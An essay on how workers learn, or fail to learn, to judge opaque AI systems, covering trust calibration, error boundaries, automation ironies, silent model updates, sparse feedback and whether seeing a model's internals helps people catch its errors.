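# Learning to judge opaque AI systems, and the risk of workforce dependence

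## What does it take to judge an AI system, and what makes one opaque?

Evaluative skill, in work with artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability to tell when a system's output or action is wrong and to predict where the system is likely to fail. Many workplaces rely on this skill when they give staff a system that drafts, predicts or recommends, and expect them to catch its mistakes and make the final decision. It is less obvious how people acquire the skill when the system is opaque, meaning its users cannot see, or cannot follow, how it reaches its results. Researchers who studied autopilots and process plants had this worry decades ago, before modern AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

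*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who decides whether to enrol each patient going home in a support programme. The programme is expensive, but it lowers the chance that the patient will soon be back in hospital. An AI system predicts which patients will be back, and it is right 95% of the time. The doctor reads each prediction and either acts on it or overrides it. After a year, she has come to believe that she can follow the system's predictions for elderly patients.

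This doctor might have at least three different skills. She might recognize that a prediction is wrong, for example because she knows that the patient lives alone and the record does not mention it. This draws mostly on medical knowledge. She might also know the system's failure patterns, which are describable kinds of cases on which it is wrong unusually often, so that she can tell before seeing a prediction which patients it tends to get wrong. That takes knowledge of this particular system, which medical knowledge can't replace. Or she might be able to judge whether the hospital should use this system for this purpose at all, which requires knowing the alternatives, the consequences of mistakes, and whether readmission is the right thing to predict.

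Research has mostly studied whether people accept or reject an AI system's output. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this leaves out the earlier decision to delegate. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly identifies the shorter path and the hiker takes it, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Checking the output more carefully would not have settled whether "which path is shorter?" was the right question to hand to a tool.

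The doctor could also be an expert user without having any of these abilities. She could enter records without errors, read the score at a glance and get through her list in half the time. These are skills in using the tool, and they would look the same on a day when its predictions were wrong.

### When to accept and when to take over

Some arithmetic gives a sense of what it is worth to know where a system fails. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. The worker, unaided, is right on 80% of both. One case in ten is unusual. Over 1,000 cases:

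| What the worker does | Errors on 900 routine cases | Errors on 100 unusual cases | Share right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's output | 45 | 40 | 91.5% |
| Never accepts it | 180 | 20 | 80% |
| Takes over the unusual cases only | 45 | 20 | 93.5% |
| Takes over one case in ten at random | 58.5 | 38 | 90.35% |

The worker who knows which cases to take over is more accurate than either the AI alone or the worker alone. The gain over accepting every AI output is only two percentage points, but that is nearly a quarter of the remaining errors. The worker who steps in just as often, but at random, is less accurate than the one who accepts every output.

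If the worker takes over a share *s* of the unusual cases and a share *f* of the routine ones, the overall share of correct decisions is 0.915 + 0.02*s* − 0.135*f*. Even a worker who catches every unusual case loses the whole benefit by also taking over about 15% of the routine ones, because routine cases are so much more common.

The table leaves out effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, put it in. In their model a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses *β*, and doing the task oneself costs *λ* in time and trouble. If the worker's own accuracy is *a*, it pays to accept whenever the chance that the AI is right is at least

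*a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

If *a* is 80% and effort carries no penalty, the threshold is 80%, and the worker should take over the unusual cases. If *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5, the threshold drops to 55%, and the worker should accept the AI's output on unusual cases too, even though the worker would be right more often. So accepting a wrong output is not always evidence of poor judgement, because sometimes checking is not worth the effort. To use the formula, the worker has to know how likely the AI is to be right *on this case*. Bansal and colleagues assume that the system reports an accurate confidence figure and that the worker believes it. Without such a figure, the worker has to estimate this from experience.

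### Trust, reliance and mental models

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation, is the source of the standard terms. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, here the act of following a system's output. People often rely on the systems they trust, but they may also trust a system they have no time to switch on, or distrust one they have no choice but to use.

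People can trust automation too much or too little. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, rejecting them and losing much of their potential benefit. The tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available information shows it is wrong is called automation bias.

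Lee and See use several measures of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A worker in the example above who believes the system is right about nine times in ten is well calibrated on average, but has no way of deciding which case to take over. Calibrated trust is therefore used here in a stricter sense, to mean trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand.

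To have that, a person needs a mental model, a working idea of what the system does, what it can do and where it fails. Bansal and colleagues, in the 2019 paper, reduce this to a yes-or-no judgement that researchers can test, which is whether the person trusts the AI to get each possible input right. The doctor's rule about elderly patients is a mental model of this minimal kind. Richer models can draw on what Lee and See list as the bases of trust: *performance* (what the system has done so far), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (what its designers built it for). People also infer one of these from another, such as guessing how a system works from its track record, or the reverse.

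Appropriate reliance is hard to measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from their review that asking people how much they trust a system does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. The accuracy of final decisions doesn't show this either, since the worker who accepts everything scores 91.5% with no evaluative skill. A better test is to record the person's own answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final decision. Where the first answer and the advice disagreed, researchers can check whether the person switched when the AI was right and kept their answer when it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with some kind of objective metric. The participants in 20 of them were novices, which limits how well the findings apply to doctors, programmers and other skilled workers.

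We can call trust calibrated only if someone knows which outputs were correct and the standard of correctness doesn't change. Benk and Sokol point out that for many decisions neither condition holds. For example, people can check records to see whether a patient came back to hospital, but they may never be able to establish whether a draft strategy was the right one.

### Four sources of opacity

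People call AI systems opaque for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

*Commercial secrecy*, where a company knows something and does not publish it, is the simplest kind of opacity. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop may reflect new indicators and newly included companies, but most of the companies scored the year before also went down, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. This gap matters especially for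 judging a system, because a model trained on the test questions can get a high score that is little evidence of how well it will handle new work.

*Technical complexity* would remain even if every company published everything. A modern language model produces each word through calculations over billions of numbers, and reading those numbers does not tell a person why the model gave one answer rather than another. An organisation that downloads a model with public weights (the numbers themselves) and runs it on its own machines still cannot follow the computation. Lee and See saw trust as what guides people in this situation, where the machinery is too complex for complete understanding to be practical.

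*Work done out of sight* is another kind of opacity, in which the steps might be intelligible but the user never sees them. An AI agent (a system that takes a goal, plans steps and carries them out with software tools) may search, discard, retry and edit many times before it hands over a result. Chat systems can also hide steps from the user. The provider may place standing instructions ahead of the user's question, or route the question to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers of AI models but measured neither practice, because outsiders cannot inspect the standing instructions and no provider's responses disclose the routing.

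Finally, *versions change without notice*, which can invalidate what a user has already learned. In the readmission case, the developer replaces the system with one that is more accurate overall, at 98%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. The rule that the doctor took a year to develop now misleads her.

Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this with paid online workers in a simple inspection game. An AI assistant labelled objects as defective or not, and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting averaged out to zero, so workers could make money only by learning where the assistant failed. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. When the improved assistant made errors on kinds of objects it used to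 label correctly, the teams of worker and assistant did worse than teams whose assistant had never improved. They did better when the update added no new errors. The game is artificial, and its errors follow a simple rule such as "blue and square", but new errors can also mislead people who have learned a less tidy pattern.

Real providers change their systems a good deal. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the test. The fourth was still available under the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but about four fifths as much as before. Providers promised notice periods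 of zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to the period it promised.

Abraham and Bucknall use the term *silent update* for a change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users without a matching public disclosure. Providers disclose many changes in release notes, but none of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests. An unchanged name does not show that the model is the same, since the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

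Sometimes the provider also has trouble detecting a change. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped, and they described very different symptoms. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was three unrelated changes to the product around the model, each reaching different users on its own schedule. The model's weights had not changed. One change was an instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse in combination with other changes and which Anthropic removed four days later. Individual programmers had much less evidence than Anthropic, which wrote that it had at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the problem.

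### Bainbridge's ironies

Opacity keeps people from learning about the machine, and automation can also make them lose their knowledge of the task. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of this second problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. The paper describes how designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

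Both jobs need abilities that operators lose, or never develop, under this arrangement. Physical control skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of monitoring. Bainbridge argued that the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked, and that people taught it in a classroom without practice will not understand or remember much of it. Operators also have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than average. The first generation of monitors could rely on what they had learned as manual operators, but later generations would not have that experience.

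Operators also lose their grasp of what the process is doing, and they lose it faster than their skill. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an automated plant by an alarm hasn't had that chance and must act on very little information. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for both losses: people who only supervise an automated process lose the skill to run it and their grasp of its current state, so they perform badly when they have to step in.

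If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person monitoring it cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

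Bainbridge bases her argument on plant experience and other people's studies, with little measurement of her own. Her operators had seconds or minutes to act on a running process, whereas someone checking an AI-written contract can usually take time to think, so her point about speed applies to some uses of AI more than others. Her point about practice does not depend on how quickly someone must act.

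### The argument in steps

The case for concern about opaque AI at work combines two problems. People cannot see how the system works, and they no longer get the practice they once did.

1. Judging an AI system is something people have to learn. Neither general intelligence nor fluency with the tool supplies it.
2. People learn it through exposure, either to how the system works or to where it fails.
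3. An opaque system gives its users neither kind of exposure.
4. People who work with opaque systems therefore do not learn to judge them, however long they use them.
5. A workforce that never learns to judge its tools, and meanwhile hands them more and more of its work, becomes dependent: it can neither do the task without AI nor tell whether the AI does it well.

Opacity, as defined above, concerns how a system reaches its results, so people can sometimes see the failures of even a completely opaque system. The doctor may know nothing about the algorithm and still see which patients return to the ward within the month. Anyone who defends the argument must also show that failures stay hidden, or that people see them and do not learn from them.

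Dependence can likewise mean losing the ability to do the work or the ability to check it, and losing one does not automatically mean losing the other. An accountant who could no longer do a year's books by hand might still notice at once that the software had got them wrong. Bainbridge, however, expects the two abilities to go together, because people get the knowledge they need for checking by doing the work.

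## Why might daily use fail to teach people when an AI system is wrong?

The fourth step of the argument is that people do not learn to judge opaque systems, however long they work with them. This goes against ordinary experience, because people learn to judge many things without knowing how they work. For example, nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. They had seen enough sick infants to recognize the signs, though at first they couldn't tell researchers how they knew.

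The nurses are an example in Kahneman and Klein (2009), *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Daniel Kahneman had long studied the flaws of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had long studied the skill of people like fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions under which experience produces skill. The environment has to contain cues that reliably predict what happens next. People also need a chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

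Experience can make people confident even without these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but his feeling of certainty did not go away. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task. They separate expertise, which comes from experience and training, from intelligence, the general ability to reason. This distinction supports the first step of the argument, that even a clever person has to learn to judge a particular system.

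The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a blog post on the idea, gives Hogarth's example of weather forecasting as a kind environment. His example of a wicked one involves an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

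For someone learning to judge an AI system, regularity means that the system's errors correlate with something the user can see. Feedback means finding out quickly and clearly whether an output was right.

### A case in which people do learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how people learn a system's *error boundary*, the line between inputs it gets right and inputs it gets wrong. They used the inspection game described above, whose AI assistant is called Marvin. Workers could not see how Marvin reached its labels, but after every round they saw what their decision had earned.

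On average, their decisions moved closer to the best possible ones over the rounds. So opacity alone does not stop people from learning where a system fails. The fourth step of the argument is too strong, because it can hold only where errors are irregular or feedback is poor.

Learning was slow even under these conditions. In one version, objects had three visible features and Marvin was wrong only on small circles. According to her log, one worker learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to overrule it on those too, made a mistake on another small red one, and only then worked out that colour made no difference. Most of her wrong decisions came before about round 45.

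Bansal and colleagues describe two properties that affect how easily people learn a boundary. A boundary is *parsimonious* if a short rule describes it. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of two features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two such combinations. They also generally scored lower when they could see more features. A boundary is *stochastic* if the rule holds only some of the time, for example if a system is wrong about 90% of young patients with low blood pressure and right about the other 10%. Workers found stochastic boundaries harder to learn. Such boundaries often arise because the user can't see a feature that matters, so cases that differ for the system look the same to the user.

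Each version of the game had only 25 workers. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some slow learners. There is still little research of this kind. *Navigating AI Errors*, a human-factors paper from July 2026, notes that little earlier work compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

### Errors that look right

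In the game, the score revealed every mistake, but at work the person reading the output is often the only source of feedback. If an error looks right to them, they count it as a success. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI are plausible enough to pass as ordinary work, and that over time they weaken the habits and procedures that would have caught them.

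*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics research problems from specialists and gave them to five AI agents. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. An expert would have spotted some of the weaker agents' errors at once. On one problem in four-dimensional spacetime, two of these agents used formulas from the right paper that hold only in five dimensions. A reader who checked that the paper existed and that the formulas matched it would have found nothing wrong.

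One of the stronger agents, which ran Anthropic's Opus 5.5, made subtler errors. In one problem, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the question specified. So, at least in this set of problems, the better agents made fewer errors for users to learn from, and those errors were harder to notice.

### Errors that nobody discovers

Users can't learn from an error, even one that would be obvious in hindsight, if they never find out the outcome. Sometimes the user's own action hides what would otherwise have happened. Suppose the readmission system flags a patient, the doctor enrols him in the support programme, and he stays out of hospital. The prediction looks wrong, but it might well have come true without the programme. Similarly, an employer who turns down applicants on an AI system's advice doesn't find out how they would have done in the job.

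Feedback can also be good for one part of a task and poor for another. Kahneman and Klein observe that financial analysts and psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they earn on the short-term judgements carries over to the long-term ones. A programmer is in a similar position with AI-written code. The programmer can see within seconds whether it runs, but may not discover a security hole for months. If an agent wrote the code, the programmer may also not have seen most of the steps.

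Some recommendations, like the draft strategy mentioned earlier, cannot be checked against a right answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a partial substitute. Vardi and Sedoc ask a language model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reverse the order of the options, add detail, and move to related situations. If the recommendation flips when only the order has changed, there is no good reason to rely on it. Recommendations that survived more of these changes tended to be ones on which independent people agreed. This held for all seven models tested and was statistically significant for six. These checks give a user some feedback without a known answer, but they cannot expose a recommendation that is consistently wrong, particularly if most people would make the same mistake.

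### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a system is wrong on a share *p* of uses, and the errors fall at random. The chance of seeing no error in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 uses without an error, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, for any *n* above 30, to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication.

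A surgeon will usually find out about a disastrous complication, but a person using AI may notice only a share *d* of its errors. If the AI's error rate is *p*, the chance of noticing an error on any one use is *pd*, and the same steps give an upper limit on *p* of 3/(*nd*) after *n* uses with no noticed errors. If the user notices one error in five, 300 such uses provide only as much evidence as 60 uses in which every error would be noticed, and the limit is 5% instead of 1%.

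The limit is much looser for a particular kind of case. If one case in ten is unusual, as in the earlier example, only 30 of the 300 uses give any evidence about unusual cases.

| Share of errors the user notices | Highest plausible error rate, all 300 uses | Highest plausible error rate, 30 unusual uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 19% |
| 20% | 5% | 48% |
| 5% | 20% | no limit |

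A user who would notice a fifth of the errors, and has seen none, cannot rule out that the system is wrong on almost half of the unusual cases. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But users don't know what share of errors they notice (*d*), because it depends on the errors they missed. Someone who assumes they would have noticed any mistake is using the top row of the table.

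Daily use may lead to what Kasneci and Kasneci call *calibration debt*, a growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. It builds up when speed, convenience and fluent output replace checking. Each satisfactory use makes people rely on the system a little more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct this, so the mismatch may first become visible in a high-stakes case. The term comes from a perspective paper, which illustrates it with a sketched curve rather than data.

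The arithmetic above gives one way to measure the debt. After *n* clean uses, the user believes they have *n* uses' worth of evidence, but they really have only *nd*. If *d* is 0.2, the shortfall is 240 uses after 300 and 800 after 1,000. The user does learn something from each use, but their confidence grows faster than their evidence.

### How many failures does it take?

Noticing one failure is rarely enough to change how a person thinks an AI system works. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 students in a graduate data-science course in spring 2025. They worked in an online notebook with a built-in assistant, Google's Gemini, which often had no access to the column names in their data. Gemini made up names, and the code stopped with an error message.

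One novice responded by telling the assistant not to use columns that did not exist. The errors continued, and the student commented that Perplexity, another AI product, could do it. The student needed more than five failures to realize that this assistant could not see the data and that they had to revise their understanding of the assistant. A more experienced student who hit the same kind of error looked up the real column name, put it into the code and moved on.

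This is one student, so "more than five" is not a general figure. Still, the student got the rapid, unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein call for. The student could tell from the message that the code was wrong, but not that the assistant could not see the data, and already had another explanation for the error. Many students in the course kept assuming that the assistant could see their data even after the instructor had demonstrated its limits. Across the homework, a background in programming and data science predicted higher grades, while self-rated experience with AI did not. Grades measure evaluative skill only loosely, but the result gives no sign that familiarity with AI alone was enough.

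When failures are rare and hard to notice, a user takes a long time to see even five. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and the user notices a fifth of the errors, the user sees one failure in every 500 uses. Seeing five takes 2,500 uses on average, or about a year at ten uses per working day. Those five would reveal a pattern only if they were of the same kind. This is a reason to consider deliberately showing people failures.

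### Uneven abilities and changing versions

People usually generalize from one task to similar ones. If a colleague can write a good poem in Spanish, we expect them to be able to write one of exactly 25 words. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, use this pair of tasks to show that language models can be good at one and bad at the other. They describe the line between what models do well and what they do badly as invisible and moving. Some of their examples of weakness, such as miscounting the letters in a word, come from older models.

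Recent systems are uneven in this way too. Chandra and colleagues ran every problem twice, once with web search and once without. Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems each time, but not the same 46. With web access, it used the wrong starting data on one problem and produced no valid answer on another, though it solved both without web access. It solved a third problem only with web access. GLM 5.3, one of the weaker agents, solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without, mostly because of a sign error early in a set of linked problems. Each agent had only one run under each condition, so chance may explain much of this. But this is how a stochastic boundary looks to a user, who sees the same system get the same problem right one day and wrong the next for no visible reason.

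Updates then change which cases the system gets wrong, as in the updating experiment described earlier, where workers did eventually settle into a new routine. Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates in three high-stakes domains and showed that developers can retrain a system to avoid new errors on cases it used to get right, usually with some loss of overall accuracy. These results date from 2019 and concern systems that sort cases into categories. Language models do far more kinds of tasks, so there are more tasks on which a new version may behave differently.

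An update also sets *n* back to zero, unless the user knows that the new version fails in the same places, because the 300 clean uses were evidence about the old version. Two of the four models that Facchini tested were no longer available within a year, which is about as long as it would take to notice five failures in the example above. If the provider doesn't announce the update, the user keeps relying on the old count.

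### When the AI is better than its checker

In the cases so far, the user could recognize an error when looking at it. They may not be able to when the system is better at the task than they are. The best agent in the physics test, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems when it had web access. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they went back to the specialists who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case.

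*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions on which existing tests had marked every attempt by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, as wrong. In three tests based on published exercises and similar problems, 148 of the 152 apparent errors were faults in the question, the reference answer or the grading, and only four were the model's mistakes. In one case, an automatic grader gave no credit for the tension in a rope because the model had written the correct expression in an equivalent form. Many of the faults came from crude grading software rather than human misjudgement, but anyone who trusted the marks would have concluded that the model was bad at problems it could solve.

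The opening section's example shows how this affects an ordinary worker. Suppose the question is yes or no, and the worker and the AI make mistakes independently. On routine cases, where the AI is right 95% of the time and the worker 80%, they disagree on 23% of cases, and the worker is right in about one disagreement in six. On unusual cases, where the AI's accuracy drops to 60% and the worker's stays at 80%, the worker is right in nearly three disagreements out of four. A worker who blames the AI for every disagreement will therefore draw mostly false lessons from routine cases and mostly true ones from unusual cases, and will have trouble telling which lessons are true.

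The physicists settled their disputes by rechecking the derivations and being willing to find the mistake in their own work. So people can still judge a system that outperforms them, but doing so takes time that most workplaces don't set aside. It is easier when the person checking can get the answer from another source. The doctor can learn from the system without predicting readmissions better than it does, as long as she finds out which patients came back and accounts for the programme's effect. If she can compare the system only with her own opinion, she may not be able to tell a very good answer from a serious mistake.

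## Do people need to see inside a system to trust it correctly?

People can learn to judge a system by seeing how it works or by seeing where it fails. If they struggle to learn its weaknesses from its results, it seems natural to show them how it works. Some people make the weaker argument that calibrated trust is impossible without this, because nobody can know which outputs to believe without access to the process behind them. This overlooks what people can learn from seeing the system fail.

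In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) give a good example of what internals can reveal. They wanted a case on which a simple model of apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York would go badly wrong. The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they could see that it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They made this apartment up because their sales data contained no suitable one, so studying the model's past predictions would not have turned up this case.

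### Trust without transparency

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that trust has never required transparency. We trust other people without seeing into their minds, and soldiers trust military dogs, which can also act unpredictably. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI, especially in war and medicine, see themselves as handlers rather than users. A handler knows what the animal has been trained to do and develops a feel for when it might misbehave. If an opaque weapon system worked as intended in tests under a great many conditions, people could reasonably call it capable and reliable without knowing how it reached its decisions.

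This shows that people can trust what they can't see into, but not that their trust is calibrated. In one of Wood's own examples, pet owners often trust their animal more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why it behaves as it does. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good at predicting what the animal will do, and that prediction takes some technical knowledge. Pets also don't change as much overnight as an AI system can after an update.

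In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a more demanding case for opaque systems in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. On this view, a hospital should judge an AI system as it judges a drug, by whether careful trials show that it works for the purpose at hand.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) offers a general theory, developed for computer simulations. A simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could check, so it is opaque to the scientists who use it. They can still be justified in believing its results if it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, whether or not the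 drinker understands the machine.

They list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

- *Verification and validation*: the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
- *Robustness*: models built in different ways give the same result.
- *History*: the record of successes and failures.
- *Expert knowledge*, which they consider weak on its own.

Scientists also need reasons to think these methods are themselves reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

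Their theory relies on more transparency than the espresso machine example suggests. To verify a simulation, specialists compare the program with equations that people wrote down beforehand. No such equations exist for what a language model is supposed to do when it drafts a contract. Robustness is also harder to establish, since two language models may agree only because they share much of their training text. Trust in a language model therefore has to rest mostly on its track record.

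### Where a track record runs out

Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to stay reliable only in "a similar situation", and it can be hard to tell what counts as similar. Take the example from the opening section, in which the AI is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones. If a share *u* of the cases is unusual, its overall accuracy is

0.95 − 0.35*u*.

With one unusual case in ten, this comes to 91.5%. Suppose a second organisation sees that figure and buys the system, but half of its own cases are unusual. The system will then be right only 77.5% of the time, which is worse than the 80% its workers manage unaided. The two would be equal if about 43% of cases were unusual. The record was accurate and the system hasn't changed, but the buyer also needed to know which kinds of cases the system gets wrong more often. It could have learned this from the system's internals,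 or from a record that gave separate results for each kind of case.

In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, a talk on decades of automation research, the psychologist Chris Wickens describes failures so rare that a typical user never meets one. Users can learn about such failures from a pooled record, even though almost none of them could do so alone. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, 1,000 people who each use it 300 times will together meet about 300 failures. Pooling does not help with conditions that none of them has met.

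### A proof that nobody had read

People don't need to rely on a system's track record if they can check its output. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the repeated manual checking that mathematicians have always done. According to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), there was no human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

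At one line per second, without a break, reading the code would take 197 days. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct and expressed "full confidence" in it. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Their confidence rested on four checks:

1. Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
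2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and that the theorems depended on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

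So people can justifiably trust a result without having read the work behind it. Their trust doesn't depend on how often Claude is right, or on whether this problem resembles others it has solved, because any invalid step in the proof should make the check fail. Some transparency is still necessary, because people must understand the statement, which is short, and have good reason to trust the checking programs, which do a much simpler job than finding the proof.

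A successful check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with AI help, that still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The check also covers only this proof, so it gives no reason to believe the next thing Claude produces.

Few workplace tasks have a checker like this, because the checker needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis before mathematicians had the proof. Nobody can write an equally exact statement of what makes a contract fair or a discharge plan sensible. Some jobs have partial checks. Programmers can run tests, and accountants can see whether the books balance. But an automatic check covers only what someone thought to specify, so the books can balance even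 with a payment in the wrong account.

### What people do with a formula they can read

Most workers therefore need some other way to judge an output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants to test whether seeing the formula used to predict apartment prices helped. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the formula.

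In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two features of the apartment or all eight. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so in that sense they understood the model better. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following them more closely would have improved their accuracy. On the invented apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

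The other two experiments suggest why. The formula no longer put people at a disadvantage when they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. The disadvantage also essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

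The same formula that helped the researchers find a failure made it harder for participants to notice one. The researchers knew how to read the formula and were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to estimate a price. The participants were laypeople using one simple model, and a professional valuer might have done better.

*From Use to Oversight* reports a similar result with a language model. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also covered how it generated its suggestions. The researchers then planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

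People who had learned how the assistant worked did better on questions about it and found it easier to use, but they wrote letters with more errors. Planted mistakes appeared in 22.6% of the suggestions they accepted, compared with 14.6% in the other group. They also accepted nearly twice as many flawed suggestions per word of text.

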